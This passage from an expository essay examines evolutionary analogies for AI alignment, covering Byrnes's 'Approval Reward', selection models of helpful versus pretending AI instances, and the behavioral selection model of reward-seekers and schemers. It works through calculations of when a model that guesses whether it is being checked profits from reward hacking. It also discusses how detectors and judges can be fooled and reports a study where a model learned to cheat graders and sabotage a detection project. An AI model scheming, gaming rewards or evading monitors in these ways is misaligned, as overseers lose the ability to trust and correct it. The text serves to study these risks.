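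Pope also rejects the usual account of contraception, in which evolution trained humans on the savannah and they stopped pursuing reproductive success once released into the modern world. He regards a woman who takes the pill and her distant ancestors as products of two separate training runs, because her brain learned from its rewards in a modern town. He concludes that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is no evidence that an AI system's values will go wrong.

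The distinction is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. The woman is an example of a reward function that led to many children in one environment and few in another, not of a trained system that behaves differently in a new place. Developers who reuse a reward function to train a larger model, or to train it on new tasks, could have the same problem. Unlike evolution, they can examine the new model before they release it, so they are more likely to notice the problem.

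### A search that programmers do not run

If AI training corresponds to a human lifetime, we still have to explain where the reward function comes from. Evolution found the human reward function by trial and error. Geneticists often estimate that early human populations had about 10,000 breeding adults. Over the 12,000 generations of modern humans, that makes 120 million lives, each a trial of a slightly different set of drives. Drives such as parental love are much older than our species, so the full search was far longer.

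Programmers write a reward function themselves, and a model then learns under it. They may try several versions and keep the one that gives the best results, which is a small search like evolution's. Experimenters could test tens of thousands of reward functions on simulated creatures because simulating each creature's life took little computation. Nobody can afford that many training runs of a large model, although developers can try ideas on small models first.

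The search would also need to test reward functions in conditions where prosocial drives are an advantage. An innate wish for approval could spread among early humans because they lived with people who remembered their behaviour and could often sense their motives. If developers tried a million reward functions and kept whichever produced the best computer code, they would have little reason to expect the winning function to include a reward for approval.

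Byrnes, the critic in the previous section's debate about AI rights, argued there that nearly everyone innately wants to do what people they respect would admire. He calls the source of this wish "Approval Reward". In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he predicts that an AI system that gets its abilities mainly from reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, which he does not expect them to do by default.

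### How Approval Reward works

Byrnes describes a person talking to a friend, Zoe, with each paying attention to the other. The person finds it rewarding when Zoe seems pleased and unpleasant when she seems displeased, and comes to want Zoe to like them and what they do. Eventually the person reacts the same way when Zoe is absent and they only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suggests that this happens thousands of times a day and is why people take pride in keeping a norm when nobody is watching.

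Byrnes thinks an ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have this effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. He expects the robot would come to want her to notice it following the rules, which would give it no reason to follow them when she is out of the room.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on actions and their visible effects. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, although some researchers use curiosity rewards, which depend on what the learner already knows. Byrnes believes human social drives differ because they also respond to what a person is thinking.

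Byrnes uses a spider to explain how this could work. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in front of someone, but no circuit can directly detect a spider that the person knows is behind the sofa. If spiders were unpleasant only when seen, people would learn to close their eyes to feel better. Byrnes proposes that the thought of the hidden spider comes to produce a real penalty through the same kind of learning that makes the father uneasy before his daughter cries. In the same way, the thought of Zoe's disappointment could be unpleasant even though Zoe is a hundred miles away.

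Approval Reward may explain too much. Byrnes says that a teenager who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor, and an adult who saves for a car, usually keep going because they feel proud straight away. If they tell no one about their plans, he suggests that they probably imagine telling someone. But people can imagine a friend approving of almost any sensible behaviour, so examples like these are weak evidence. A better test would be to find the brain circuit that produces Approval Reward and study people in whom it is weak. Byrnes expects that they would resemble sociopaths.

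### What building it would take

On Byrnes's account, an engineer who wanted to give an AI system something like Approval Reward would need to make four things work together:

1. The system learns to recognise people and to predict how they feel about what it does.
2. The reward function reads these predictions inside the system, instead of waiting for a person to press a button.
3. It gives a reward when the system expects approval from somebody who matters, and a penalty when the system expects disapproval.
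4. It still does this when the system is only imagining that person.

Nobody knows how to give an AI system a human-like prosocial drive. Byrnes says that researchers haven't worked out all the details of how such drives work even in humans, and that an AI system would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. A company might also leave out such a drive if including it made the system less competitive. In a companion essay, *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that there is no good solution yet and that researchers think too narrowly about what a reward function could be.

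The drive might also fail in a system that had it. One reader of Byrnes's essay worried that a powerful system would fool people into approving of it, or alter itself to get the reward more easily. Byrnes answered that he has similar concerns and no proof either way. Another reader described altering themselves in a similar way, by replacing the imagined person whose approval they wanted with a fictional character they chose. Afterwards they felt proud of selfish acts for the first time, and the deaths of people they loved hardly affected them. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that the drive's effects depend on whose approval it is aimed at.

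Language models may have picked up some of this drive without anyone building it in, because they learn from the writing of people who have it. Byrnes accepts that today's models often behave as though they cared about approval. He takes no position on whether this will last as the models become more capable, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

### Whether the limit on genes carries over

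Genes could not attach a reward to the idea of a descendant, because each brain forms that idea after birth, in neurons that genes cannot specify in advance. Developers are in a better position because pretraining gives the model concepts such as honesty before reinforcement learning begins, and developers can look for those concepts inside the model. For example, they can show it many true and false statements and search for a pattern in its internal activity that separates the two. Pope's list of alignment methods includes one for finding this kind of knowledge in a language model without human labels.

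The concept of honesty can also be put into words, so a company can ask one language model to judge whether another's answer was honest and reward the answer accordingly. The limit that ruled out a drive to spread one's genes therefore doesn't rule out a drive towards honesty in a machine.

But a developer who can name a goal, such as honesty, may still fail to train a model to have it. If the judge misses some lies, the reward favours lies that the judge will miss. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught. A lie detector inside the model can make mistakes too, and if developers train the model to satisfy the detector, the model may learn to lie in ways that it misses.

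Even an accurate reward function might not make an AI want what its programmers intended. Byrnes points to people who refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would be intensely rewarding. Someone who wanted only reward would take it, but these people have already learned to value other things and don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards match what they want for themselves. People admire this, but if an AI system altered its own reward function, its programmer would find its behaviour much harder to predict.

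Byrnes sees a trade-off in how long to train a system's wants. If training continues too long, the wants fit the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. A system that earns reward from human praise might then force people to praise it. If training stops early, the system may never learn those mistakes, but its wants will depend on what it happened to learn first and may not extend sensibly to new situations.

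Alternatively, the system could use its learned concepts directly when it chooses a plan. Byrnes has sketched a machine that rates each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. Evolution could not do anything like this. Because such a system compares a great many plans, though, it may find one that fits its idea of human control without leaving people in control.

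### Breeding machines

Evolutionary pressures may continue after training because companies copy the methods behind successful models and drop the rest. Hendrycks thinks this makes it dangerous to rely on good intentions. If one company builds a scrupulous system and its rival builds one that cuts corners and wins more customers, the second kind of system will spread even if neither company wants that.

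Boudry and Friederich accept that this meets a minimal definition of natural selection but say that the comparison with wild animals is misleading, because the people choosing between AI systems can plan ahead and selection in the wild involves no planning. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by letting the tamer ones breed, and AI companies could select for obedience in the same way. They do agree with Hendrycks that selection could well favour selfish AI systems if those systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

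The disagreement is therefore partly about how much control the breeders have. A customer can tell at once whether an AI system is cheap and quick, but may never find out that it lied. Dog breeders had the advantage that they could easily tell when a dog bit people.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts this dispute in mathematical terms. The individuals in its model are AI "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that behave the same way form a lineage, such as a family of models. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment, and an instance's "offspring" are the instances that exist in the next cycle because of it.

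An instance can either help people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or use everything it earns to make more copies of itself. They make the following assumptions:

- In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance has *m* offspring. A helpful one has *m*(1 − *c*), because helping costs a share *c* of what it earns.
- With probability *p*, the cycle instead brings a shock, such as a failure of shared equipment, that hits every instance at once. Each instance then has only *h*ₐ offspring through its own powers of recovery.
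- People support a helpful instance with probability *s*, which is at least 1/2, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Support adds *h*ₕ offspring after a shock and *mB* in a normal cycle.
- Each lineage is very large, and its instances choose independently. A share *f* of them help.

Populations multiply from one cycle to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the winning value of *f* when *h*ₕ is above zero. It depends on people's accuracy, *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if they support instances at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. If *r* is 0, no helping survives. If *r* is above 0 and *rB* ≥ *c*, every instance helps. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in the place of relatedness. If people give support only after shocks, so that *B*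 is 0, the winning share is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*,

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

The first term is easiest to understand when people never make mistakes and AI systems cannot recover alone. The lineage's average logarithm of growth is then

*p* log(*f h*ₕ) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *fc*)).

Raising *f* increases the first part and reduces the second. The two effects balance when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *fc*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. Suppose shocks come once in 50 cycles and helping takes a tenth of what an instance earns. The winning lineage then helps 0.02/0.1 = 20% of the time. A lineage that never helps grows faster until the first shock, when it dies out because nobody restores it.

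The insurance can lose its value through either of the other two terms. With the same numbers, all helping disappears if *s* falls to about 86%, because people then mistakenly give self-directed instances too much support. Even if people are perfectly accurate, helping also disappears once AI systems can recover by themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them. This resembles Boudry and Friederich's warning about systems that go feral, except that here selfishness prevails well before the systems are fully independent.

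Lo and Zhao add that people may stop checking which systems deserve support. Checking takes effort, so if everyone benefits equally from helpful systems, people who check do worse than people who leave it to others. The effects of earlier control may also fade. Suppose people no longer favour helpful systems, and helping reduces a fully helpful lineage's size relative to a selfish one by 5% per cycle. After 50 cycles without a shock, its relative size would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of what it was.

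Lo and Zhao say these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They also assume that instances choose independently, but copies of one model may all make the same choice. If a whole lineage acts together, a mixture of helping and selfishness no longer has an advantage.

### Whether selection for seeming trustworthy would be enough

One commenter on Byrnes's essay about ruthless AI thinks many early humans became good allies because they were under pressure to seem like good allies, and expects the same pressure to have the same effect on AI systems. If that pressure is enough, nobody needs to discover how Approval Reward works.

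The pressure can work without changing the reward function. Suppose some versions of a model care about users, others only pretend to, and evaluators can sometimes tell them apart. Developers who keep the versions they trust will then tend to keep the ones that care. Byrnes allows for something like this, noting that an agent's desires usually affect it only through the actions they lead to, but may also affect it if others can read its mind. He says such mind-readers might, at least in principle, get around many of the arguments that AI is hard to make safe, though he adds that this has its own problems.

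Lo and Zhao examine what happens when evaluators see only behaviour. In this part of their model, people cut the offspring of any instance they judge to be selfish, and they misjudge one honest case in ten. Helping costs 10% of an instance's offspring. An instance can also put on a display of helpfulness for 15%, or escape human control for 20%, and neither of these ever incurs the penalty. The table shows how many offspring each type has, as a share of what a selfish instance would have without penalties:

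| Penalty | Openly selfish | Really helps | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real helping wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty does not deter open selfishness, and a larger one hurts helpful instances so much when evaluators misjudge them that pretending becomes the better option. If pretending is no more burdensome than helping, real helping cannot win at any penalty.

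The danger from large penalties depends on the assumption that evaluators never catch a pretender. If they caught 5% of pretenders, a pretender facing the 90% penalty would have 0.85 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.812 offspring, slightly fewer than the 0.819 of an instance that really helps. As with the villagers judging a neighbour, a small chance of being caught can remove the advantage of pretending if the penalty is large.

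Lo and Zhao define alignment by behaviour, so their model counts a ruthless system as aligned if it always helps because helping benefits it. The commenter hopes for more than helpful behaviour. Among humans, selection could favour sincere concern because sincere people were easier to trust and the signs of concern were hard to fake. A language model learns to produce the words of sincere people during pretraining, whatever its motives. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of concern than a person's blush, and evaluators who want to select for motives need to look for other signs.

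## Whether reinforcement learning favours honest or calculating models

Byrnes expects the most capable AI systems to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. His main argument, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, is about how a machine can do anything difficult.

### Imitation and search

A program that chose its actions at random would almost never build a successful company or invent a new field of science. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, a machine could find the right actions in only two ways. One is imitation, in which the machine predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. The other is goal-directed search, in which the machine has goals for the future and looks for actions that will achieve them. Reinforcement learning and planning both use this kind of search.

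A search algorithm picks whichever action scores best, even if its designers would hate the result. Byrnes says anyone who built RL or planning systems before language models took over will remember this, and he cites a 2020 DeepMind post on systems that exploited badly specified goals. He is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips. Training a machine to imitate people, by contrast, doesn't make it ruthless by default.

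Byrnes then argues that imitation cannot take a machine far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans were in a similar position after 30,000 BC, and they invented science and industry with nobody to copy. Byrnes thinks today's language models could not do the same. Errors would pile up unless something judged new ideas by their results and decided which to keep. Over the centuries, the models would be shaped less by human writing and more by those judgements.

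He therefore thinks that either language models will keep relying on imitation and a different kind of system will overtake them, which he considers more likely, or somebody will rebuild them to rely on search. He expects ruthless systems in both cases.

| Step in the argument | Support that Byrnes offers | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult results need an explanation | Random actions almost never produce them | Very little |
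| Only imitation and search can explain them | He would expect to have heard of any other promising approach | Nobody will find a third method or a safe mixture |
| Search is ruthless unless designers prevent it | Older RL and planning systems behaved this way | Future systems will resemble the older ones |
| Going far beyond human knowledge takes search | The sealed box | Models cannot learn to invent by imitating inventors |
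| Nobody yet knows how to prevent ruthlessness | The obvious penalties teach a system not to get caught | Less obvious methods will not arrive in time |

Humans are an exception to the third step because they search for ways to get what they want, yet most of them care about others. Byrnes attributes this to the social drives that evolution gave people. He takes it as a strong hint, but not proof, that engineers could do something similar.

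The second and fourth steps drew the most objections. One commenter suggested that a model could think about a problem for a long time, write down its best work, and learn from it. Developers could also write ordinary programs that call on language models at many points. Byrnes replied that a model that learns from its own work also learns its own mistakes, and would get worse after enough rounds. He also doubted that the models in such programs could master a whole new field from notes alone. He compared this to having a succession of people invent linear algebra, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. Nobody would have time to absorb the notes and add anything, however good the notes were.

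Another commenter asked whether a model could imitate the whole process by which people invent things, including their social feelings. Byrnes thinks models imitate "Joe today" well, and also Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. But he thinks they do not learn how Joe changed during that month in a way they could apply to a subject nobody has written about.

This is a claim about what language models can do, so better models could refute it. Byrnes lists three cases in which a model that wasn't ruthless would confuse him. It definitely would if a company had trained it with RL alone, without pretraining. It probably would if RL had changed it so much that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. It might if RL had produced solutions that the pretrained model would practically never have found, however cleverly anyone sampled its answers.

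A system could also be useful or dangerous long before it could pass the sealed-box test. Developers already apply RL to models first trained to imitate people, so the more pressing question is how RL affects those models.

### The four conditions in a trained model

Byrnes says that the reasons strategy-stealing failed among early humans do not apply to AI training. He concludes that RL is at best neutral between honest and scheming models, and more likely favours scheming ones. A scheming model behaves well when observed so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. His conclusion depends on the same four conditions as the original proof about grandchildren.

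The first condition, that training can install the goal, is much easier to meet than it was for genes, because pretraining has already given a language model ideas such as "get a high score". But RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think many current models finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have raised their scores. Selection among humans likewise could not strengthen a motive that nobody had. More capable models will probably think of more hacks, and longer training will give them more chances to try them.

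A calculating model must also know what serves its goal, which includes knowing when somebody is checking. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a model may understand in general how developers train and test it, yet be unable to tell whether its current task is a test. A schemer that mistakes a test for a real opportunity gives itself away, a risk an honest model doesn't face because it isn't looking for such opportunities. Byrnes expects a very capable system to work out what people would be looking for and supply it whenever they might be watching. The commenter who proposed the other routes replied that the checkers will become more capable too, and that a more complicated world makes schemes harder to carry out. If so, the outcome depends on how much more capable the model is than its checkers.

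The third condition is that calculation takes no extra time or effort. A model can do a task faster if it doesn't first work out how the task serves a distant goal, so training that rewards speed works against schemers. A schemer that only earns reward during training might also lose its distant goal through disuse and end up pursuing only reward. Neither effect favours honesty in particular, because a habit of exploiting faulty tests is also fast. Greater capability makes calculation easier, and a clever schemer could follow habits most of the time and calculate only when something unusual came up.

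Byrnes openly assumes the last condition, that motives stay hidden. His critics think this condition is the most likely to fail, because developers can record everything a model does, replay a situation with one detail changed, and look at the model's internal activity, none of which a villager could do to a neighbour. A more capable model may hide its motives better, but more capable AI systems also help developers look for them.

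### When a hack pays

One commenter argued that a model that kept looking for safe chances to break the rules might earn less reward than one that simply followed them. This would happen if safe chances were rare and the punishment was heavy.

Suppose a hack gains the model *h* if it succeeds. Developers catch it with probability *d*, and the model then loses *P*. Its average gain is

(1 − *d*) × *h* − *d* × *P*,

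which is above zero only if *d* < *h*/(*h* + *P*). With *h* = 1 and *P* = 4, the threshold is 1/5. If developers catch more than one hack in five, hacking loses reward on average and training makes it rarer.

Now suppose that developers check 30% of tasks, and find every hack in the tasks they check. A model that hacks whenever it can averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But suppose another model can guess whether a task will be checked, with 90% accuracy, and hacks only when it guesses that the task won't be. It gets away with a hack in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of tasks, and developers catch it in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%, so its average gain is 0.63 − 0.03 × 4 = 0.51. Developers still check 30% of tasks, but they catch fewer than one in twenty of this model's hacks.

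| How often the model guesses correctly | Average gain if *P* = 4 | Average gain if *P* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | −0.25 | −5.65 |
| 70% | 0.13 | −3.11 |
| 90% | 0.51 | −0.57 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the smaller penalty, hacking benefits the model once roughly 63% of its guesses about whether developers are checking are correct. Making the penalty ten times as large raises this threshold to about 94%. No penalty deters a model that always knows when developers are checking.

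The negative numbers in the table are for a model that hacks even when it should expect to earn less by doing so. A competent ruthless model would not do that. If it could only guess at random, it would follow the rules and earn exactly what an honest model earns. Heavy penalties therefore remove models that misjudge their chances but leave ruthless models that judge them well. Byrnes calls RL neutral at best in this sense.

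The rarity of safe hacks favours honesty only if looking for them lowers the model's score. Suppose that watching for them loses the model 0.001 points on every task, because it uses up thinking that could have gone into the work. If one task in 100 offers a hack worth 0.51 points, watching gains an average of 0.0051 points per task, so the calculating model scores higher. If only one task in 1,000 does, watching gains about 0.0005 points per task and the honest model scores higher. The commenter can therefore be right, but only when watching loses more points than the hacks gain.

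In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that threatening a capable model with retraining or deletion gives it a reason to feign compliance.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris use their "behavioral selection model" to predict which motives training will leave in place. They picture an AI system's motives as competing for influence over its behaviour. When a motive leads to an action that earns reward, RL makes that action more likely and so strengthens the motive. A motive therefore gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that strengthens it, whether or not it is the motive developers wanted.

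Their example is a coding assistant. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model that rates the code. High reward leads to influence over the released assistant, and that influence has effects in the world. Three kinds of motive could earn the highest possible reward:

- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. Mallen and Shlegeris place it in a wider class of "fitness-seekers", which also includes systems that want to keep their influence after release.
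- A schemer wants something that its influence would bring about later, such as a world full of paperclips. It earns reward so that it will still be around, with the same goal, when developers release it.
- A patchwork has many narrow motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the rater elsewhere. None of them is a grand plan, but together they cover everything that earns reward.

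An honest motive, such as wanting to write code that does what the user asked, does equally well only if the reward has no flaws. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks contain a faulty test that only wrong code can pass. The honest assistant passes 980 tests and the other three pass all 1,000, so RL slightly strengthens the wrong motives. If developers repair the 20 tests, all four assistants pass all 1,000, and RL favours none of them.

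When two motives earn the same reward, their relative influence depends on how strong each was initially. Suppose an honest motive starts with nine times the influence of a calculating one. If both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at nine to one. If a small flaw in the reward lets the calculating motive gain 2% on the honest one in each round of training, the two are level after about 111 rounds, because 1.02¹¹¹ is about 9. Real training is less regular, but the example shows why the starting point and small flaws in the reward both matter, and why longer training can undo a good start.

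Mallen and Shlegeris list several influences on the starting point that favour different motives. Pretraining on human writing favours motives like those of ordinary people, and a written description of the character developers want may make that character easier for the model to adopt. Simplicity may favour reward-seeking or scheming, because one general goal can replace hundreds of narrow habits. A counting argument favours scheming, since many different long-term goals would lead a model to scheme. Speed favours the patchwork of narrow habits. Nobody knows how to weigh these influences, so the list can't be used to predict which motives a model will start with.

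The order of events in training may matter too. If developers catch and correct a model's crude hack early on, the model might never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. A few early corrections could then have a lasting effect, and calculating which motive earns the most reward would be a poor way to predict which motive the model develops.

Developers have two ways to make honest motives score better. They can fix the reward, which gets harder as they train models on more difficult tasks. Or they can change the instructions to fit the reward, for example by telling the model that in this exercise it may pass the tests by any means. A model that exploits a faulty test is then doing what it was told, so the reward no longer conflicts with following instructions.

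Companies also test models before release and change the training when they dislike the results. One possible test credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows developers will then try to train the tendency out. A schemer that recognises the test refuses, because it cares more about being released. Such tests remove reward-seekers but may leave the most competent schemers, along with the honest models. In a reply under the Alignment Forum copy of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the writer calls schemers close to the worst case. Fitness-seekers would more likely than not behave after release much as they did in training, and would probably want things more limited in scale and time.

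A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that models that behave identically in training can behave very differently after release. It also acknowledges that AI systems may change their motives by reflecting on them, an important possibility that the behavioral selection model leaves out. A person who notices that she helps others only for praise might decide to become more sincere, or might stop helping. The behavioral selection model cannot predict which of these an AI system would do.

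### Judges, character training and inspection

Honest people did well among early humans partly because others could sometimes read their motives. Optimists think developers can arrange something similar for AI systems. One commenter under Byrnes's essay expects future training to mix several kinds of reward, including scores from other, equally capable AI systems that judge whether behaviour is deceptive. The commenter compares these judges to the people whose good opinion mattered in human evolution. For instance, if some men deceived women about their commitment, women would have checked more carefully, and honest men would have found signals that deceivers could not copy. The commenter sees no reason why such signals could not also be found for AI.

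Judges help only if a model cannot predict their mistakes. Suppose each of three judges catches half of all deceptions. If their mistakes are unrelated, a deception gets past all three only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. If the judges are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, it gets past them 50% of the time, the same as with one judge. Byrnes adds that a strong learner will eventually find whatever fools a judge that never changes. Developers can keep improving the judge, but the learner is improving too.

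In character training, developers describe the character they want in writing, have a model produce answers that fit the description, and train it on those answers. One commenter thinks it more than 50% likely that such training, repeated for as long as the model keeps learning, would produce AI systems that are both capable and kind, but is less sure about superintelligence. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. A kind model might do the same, and could check its own conduct against its character as it learned. The commenter also suggested that developers could make character training a lasting share of all training so that its influence would never fade.

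Byrnes replied that even continued character training would not work for a model that kept learning indefinitely. Character training works today, he argues, because in human writing the words "I will be honest" usually come before something honest. If everyone who wrote those words had then lied, the same training would produce liars. He sees less reason for the method to keep working as a model learns more from its own results and less from human writing. Even if character training continues throughout, the rest of the training may override it if the two often conflict. How often they conflict depends on the flaws in the reward, so character training and fixing those flaws work better together than either does alone.

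Inspection means looking for a motive in the model's internal activity instead of in its behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris see an advantage in this, because a schemer can choose its words carefully but may be unable to control the details of its computation, much as people have little control over blushing. They think a model could not deliberately fool sufficiently detailed methods. Present methods may still fail for other reasons, such as an accidental change in the pattern a detector looks for.

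Byrnes accepts that inspection is an exception to his argument but expects little from it. If a detector finds that a model is scheming, and developers delete the model and repeat the same training, he expects the new model to scheme too. If they instead train the model to satisfy the detector, they may teach it to hide its thoughts. A detector responds to a particular pattern of activity, so the model can avoid triggering it by not scheming or by scheming with a different pattern. Training strengthens whichever change comes first, and a small change to the pattern may be easier to reach than a new motive.

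Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the detector out of training and using it only to decide which finished models to keep. How well this works depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a detector flags 90% of schemers and no honest models, and developers retrain from scratch until a model passes.

| Share of training runs that produce a schemer | Chance that a model which passes is a schemer |
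|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% |

If half of all training runs produce schemers, the detector makes a large difference. If every run produces one, as Byrnes expects, the only models that pass are schemers the detector missed. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether ordinary training sometimes produces honest models than about detectors. Byrnes's reply leaves out that developers can change the training method between runs and use the detector to see whether the change helped. But if they try enough methods, they will find one that defeats the detector by luck.

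Some commenters also hoped to catch schemers by testing them in invented situations. Byrnes replied that a clever enough system will be able to tell them from the real world. In the hack example, this would push the model's guesses towards 100%, where penalties no longer deter it.

### Learning conduct from what people reward

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study how long good conduct survives when an AI system moves from one set of rewards to another. In their model, many copies of an agent face the same situation, and each either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. For example, an assistant may send a document that somebody urgently wants, or withhold it because it is private. The environment then rewards the same one of these two actions for every copy. Copies that took that action multiply, and the others disappear.

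Their first theorem concerns which mixture of actions grows fastest. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%, and each successful copy leaves two copies. Over five typical generations, four of which reward the task, a lineage in which 80% of copies choose the task grows by a factor of 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6. If 90% choose the task, the factor is 1.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 2.1. If they all do, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. In general, a lineage grows fastest when the share *f* that chooses the task maximises

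*p* × log *f* + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *f*),

where *p* is how often the environment rewards the task. The best choice is *f* = *p*. An individual copy would succeed more often by always choosing the task, in 80% of generations instead of 68%.

Brennan and colleagues then compare three kinds of agent, the first of which always does the task. This kind grows fastest in a "sandbox", a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is complete. But it dies out among people who sometimes reward conduct.

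The second agent gives fixed weights to the value of the task and the importance of the rule. The theorem is that if the task has any positive weight, the agent will break any rule for a valuable enough task, including a rule that people never want it to break. For example, it will send the private document if the request is urgent enough.

The third agent learns from experience. It keeps count, in each kind of situation, of how often the environment rewarded each action. If it has met a situation *n* times and the task earned the reward *k* of those times, it chooses the task with probability

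(1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*).

The added 1 and 2 make the agent start at one half, before it has any experience. With enough experience, it comes to match what people reward, whether they insist on the rule always or only sometimes. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization.

They also prove how training in a sandbox undoes this. Suppose people have rewarded conduct 100 times out of 100, so the agent breaks the rule with probability 1/102, or about 1%. Developers then move it to a sandbox that rewards only the task. After *n* rounds there, it breaks the rule with probability (1 + *n*)/(102 + *n*), which reaches one half after 100 rounds. But its first violation will probably come within 12 rounds, because the small chances add up. With ten times as much experience with people, the reversal would take ten times as long, but the first violation would still probably come within about 37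 rounds. An agent that forgets is much easier to corrupt. If each new result moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven rounds in the sandbox are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long it spent among people.

A built-in prohibition avoids both problems, since an agent that can never take an action never learns to take it. But the designer may be wrong about what to prohibit. If people want the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage that always refuses it lasts only 20 rounds on average in this model.

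Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in simulated versions of these environments. Networks that learned to predict which action people would reward, and kept practising on their whole history, resisted the sandbox about as well as the theory predicts. After 21 rounds in each situation, they broke absolute rules about 12% of the time. Similar networks that learned only from the newest result broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds. Networks trained by RL to repeat their own successes drifted towards always taking whichever action succeeded more often, rather than matching what people reward. In the sandbox, these networks kept to the absolute rules if they practised on their whole history, but otherwise soon broke them every time.

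The theorems assume that people reward conduct accurately and that agents never manipulate their evaluators. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that nobody has yet tested the predictions on language models. These assumptions exclude the calculating model that worries Byrnes. The agent that learns from experience resists sending the document in the sandbox only because it treats a request there and the same request from a person as one situation, with one set of counts. A model that could tell the two apart would keep separate counts, so it could learn to withhold the document when people are judging and send it when only the scorer is judging. No amount of experience with people would then change what it did in the sandbox.

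## What trained models have shown so far

In 2025, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a language model that learned one standard of conduct for people and another for automatic scorers.

### A model that learned to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) continued training a pretrained model on text that included invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by RL on coding tasks from Claude's training, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on. A successful cheat made the grading program report that the code worked when it did not.

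The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They also kept testing it for misconduct that the training never rewarded, and that misconduct rose sharply at about the time the model learned to cheat. When they asked it about its goals, around half of its answers contained private reasoning about hiding a harmful aim behind a harmless reply. When they gave it programming work on a project for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

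The result bears on the first of the four conditions, that training can install the goal. RL strengthened only the cheating, yet the model also became more deceptive in situations where deception gained it nothing. This is better evidence about motives than a single instance of cheating would be, because narrow habits would not explain why the misconduct spread. But it doesn't show that the model had a settled aim of its own. The model may have learned to act like characters in human writing who cheat, and who often lie and sabotage as well.

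After ordinary safety training, which rewards harmless answers in conversation, the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but continued to misbehave in longer tasks where it used software tools. This could happen even if the model had not worked out who was watching, because the safety training covered conversations and the cheating had happened in a different kind of situation.

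The researchers found that they could prevent most of the wider misconduct by stopping the model from learning to cheat, extending the safety training to more kinds of task, or telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues made cheating likely by describing it to the model in advance and choosing tasks vulnerable to it. Their experiment therefore shows what can follow when a model learns to cheat, but gives little evidence about how often this happens in normal training.

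### Why permission changed the lesson

If a model is told to solve a problem and submits a program that cheats the tests instead, rewarding it may strengthen a willingness to deceive. The same reward may strengthen a habit of following instructions if the model was told it could pass the tests by any means.

Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed the effect with harmless traits. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction already made Spanish answers likely, so training did little to change the model's general tendency to use Spanish. The instruction didn't mention capitals, so the model learned to use them as a general habit.

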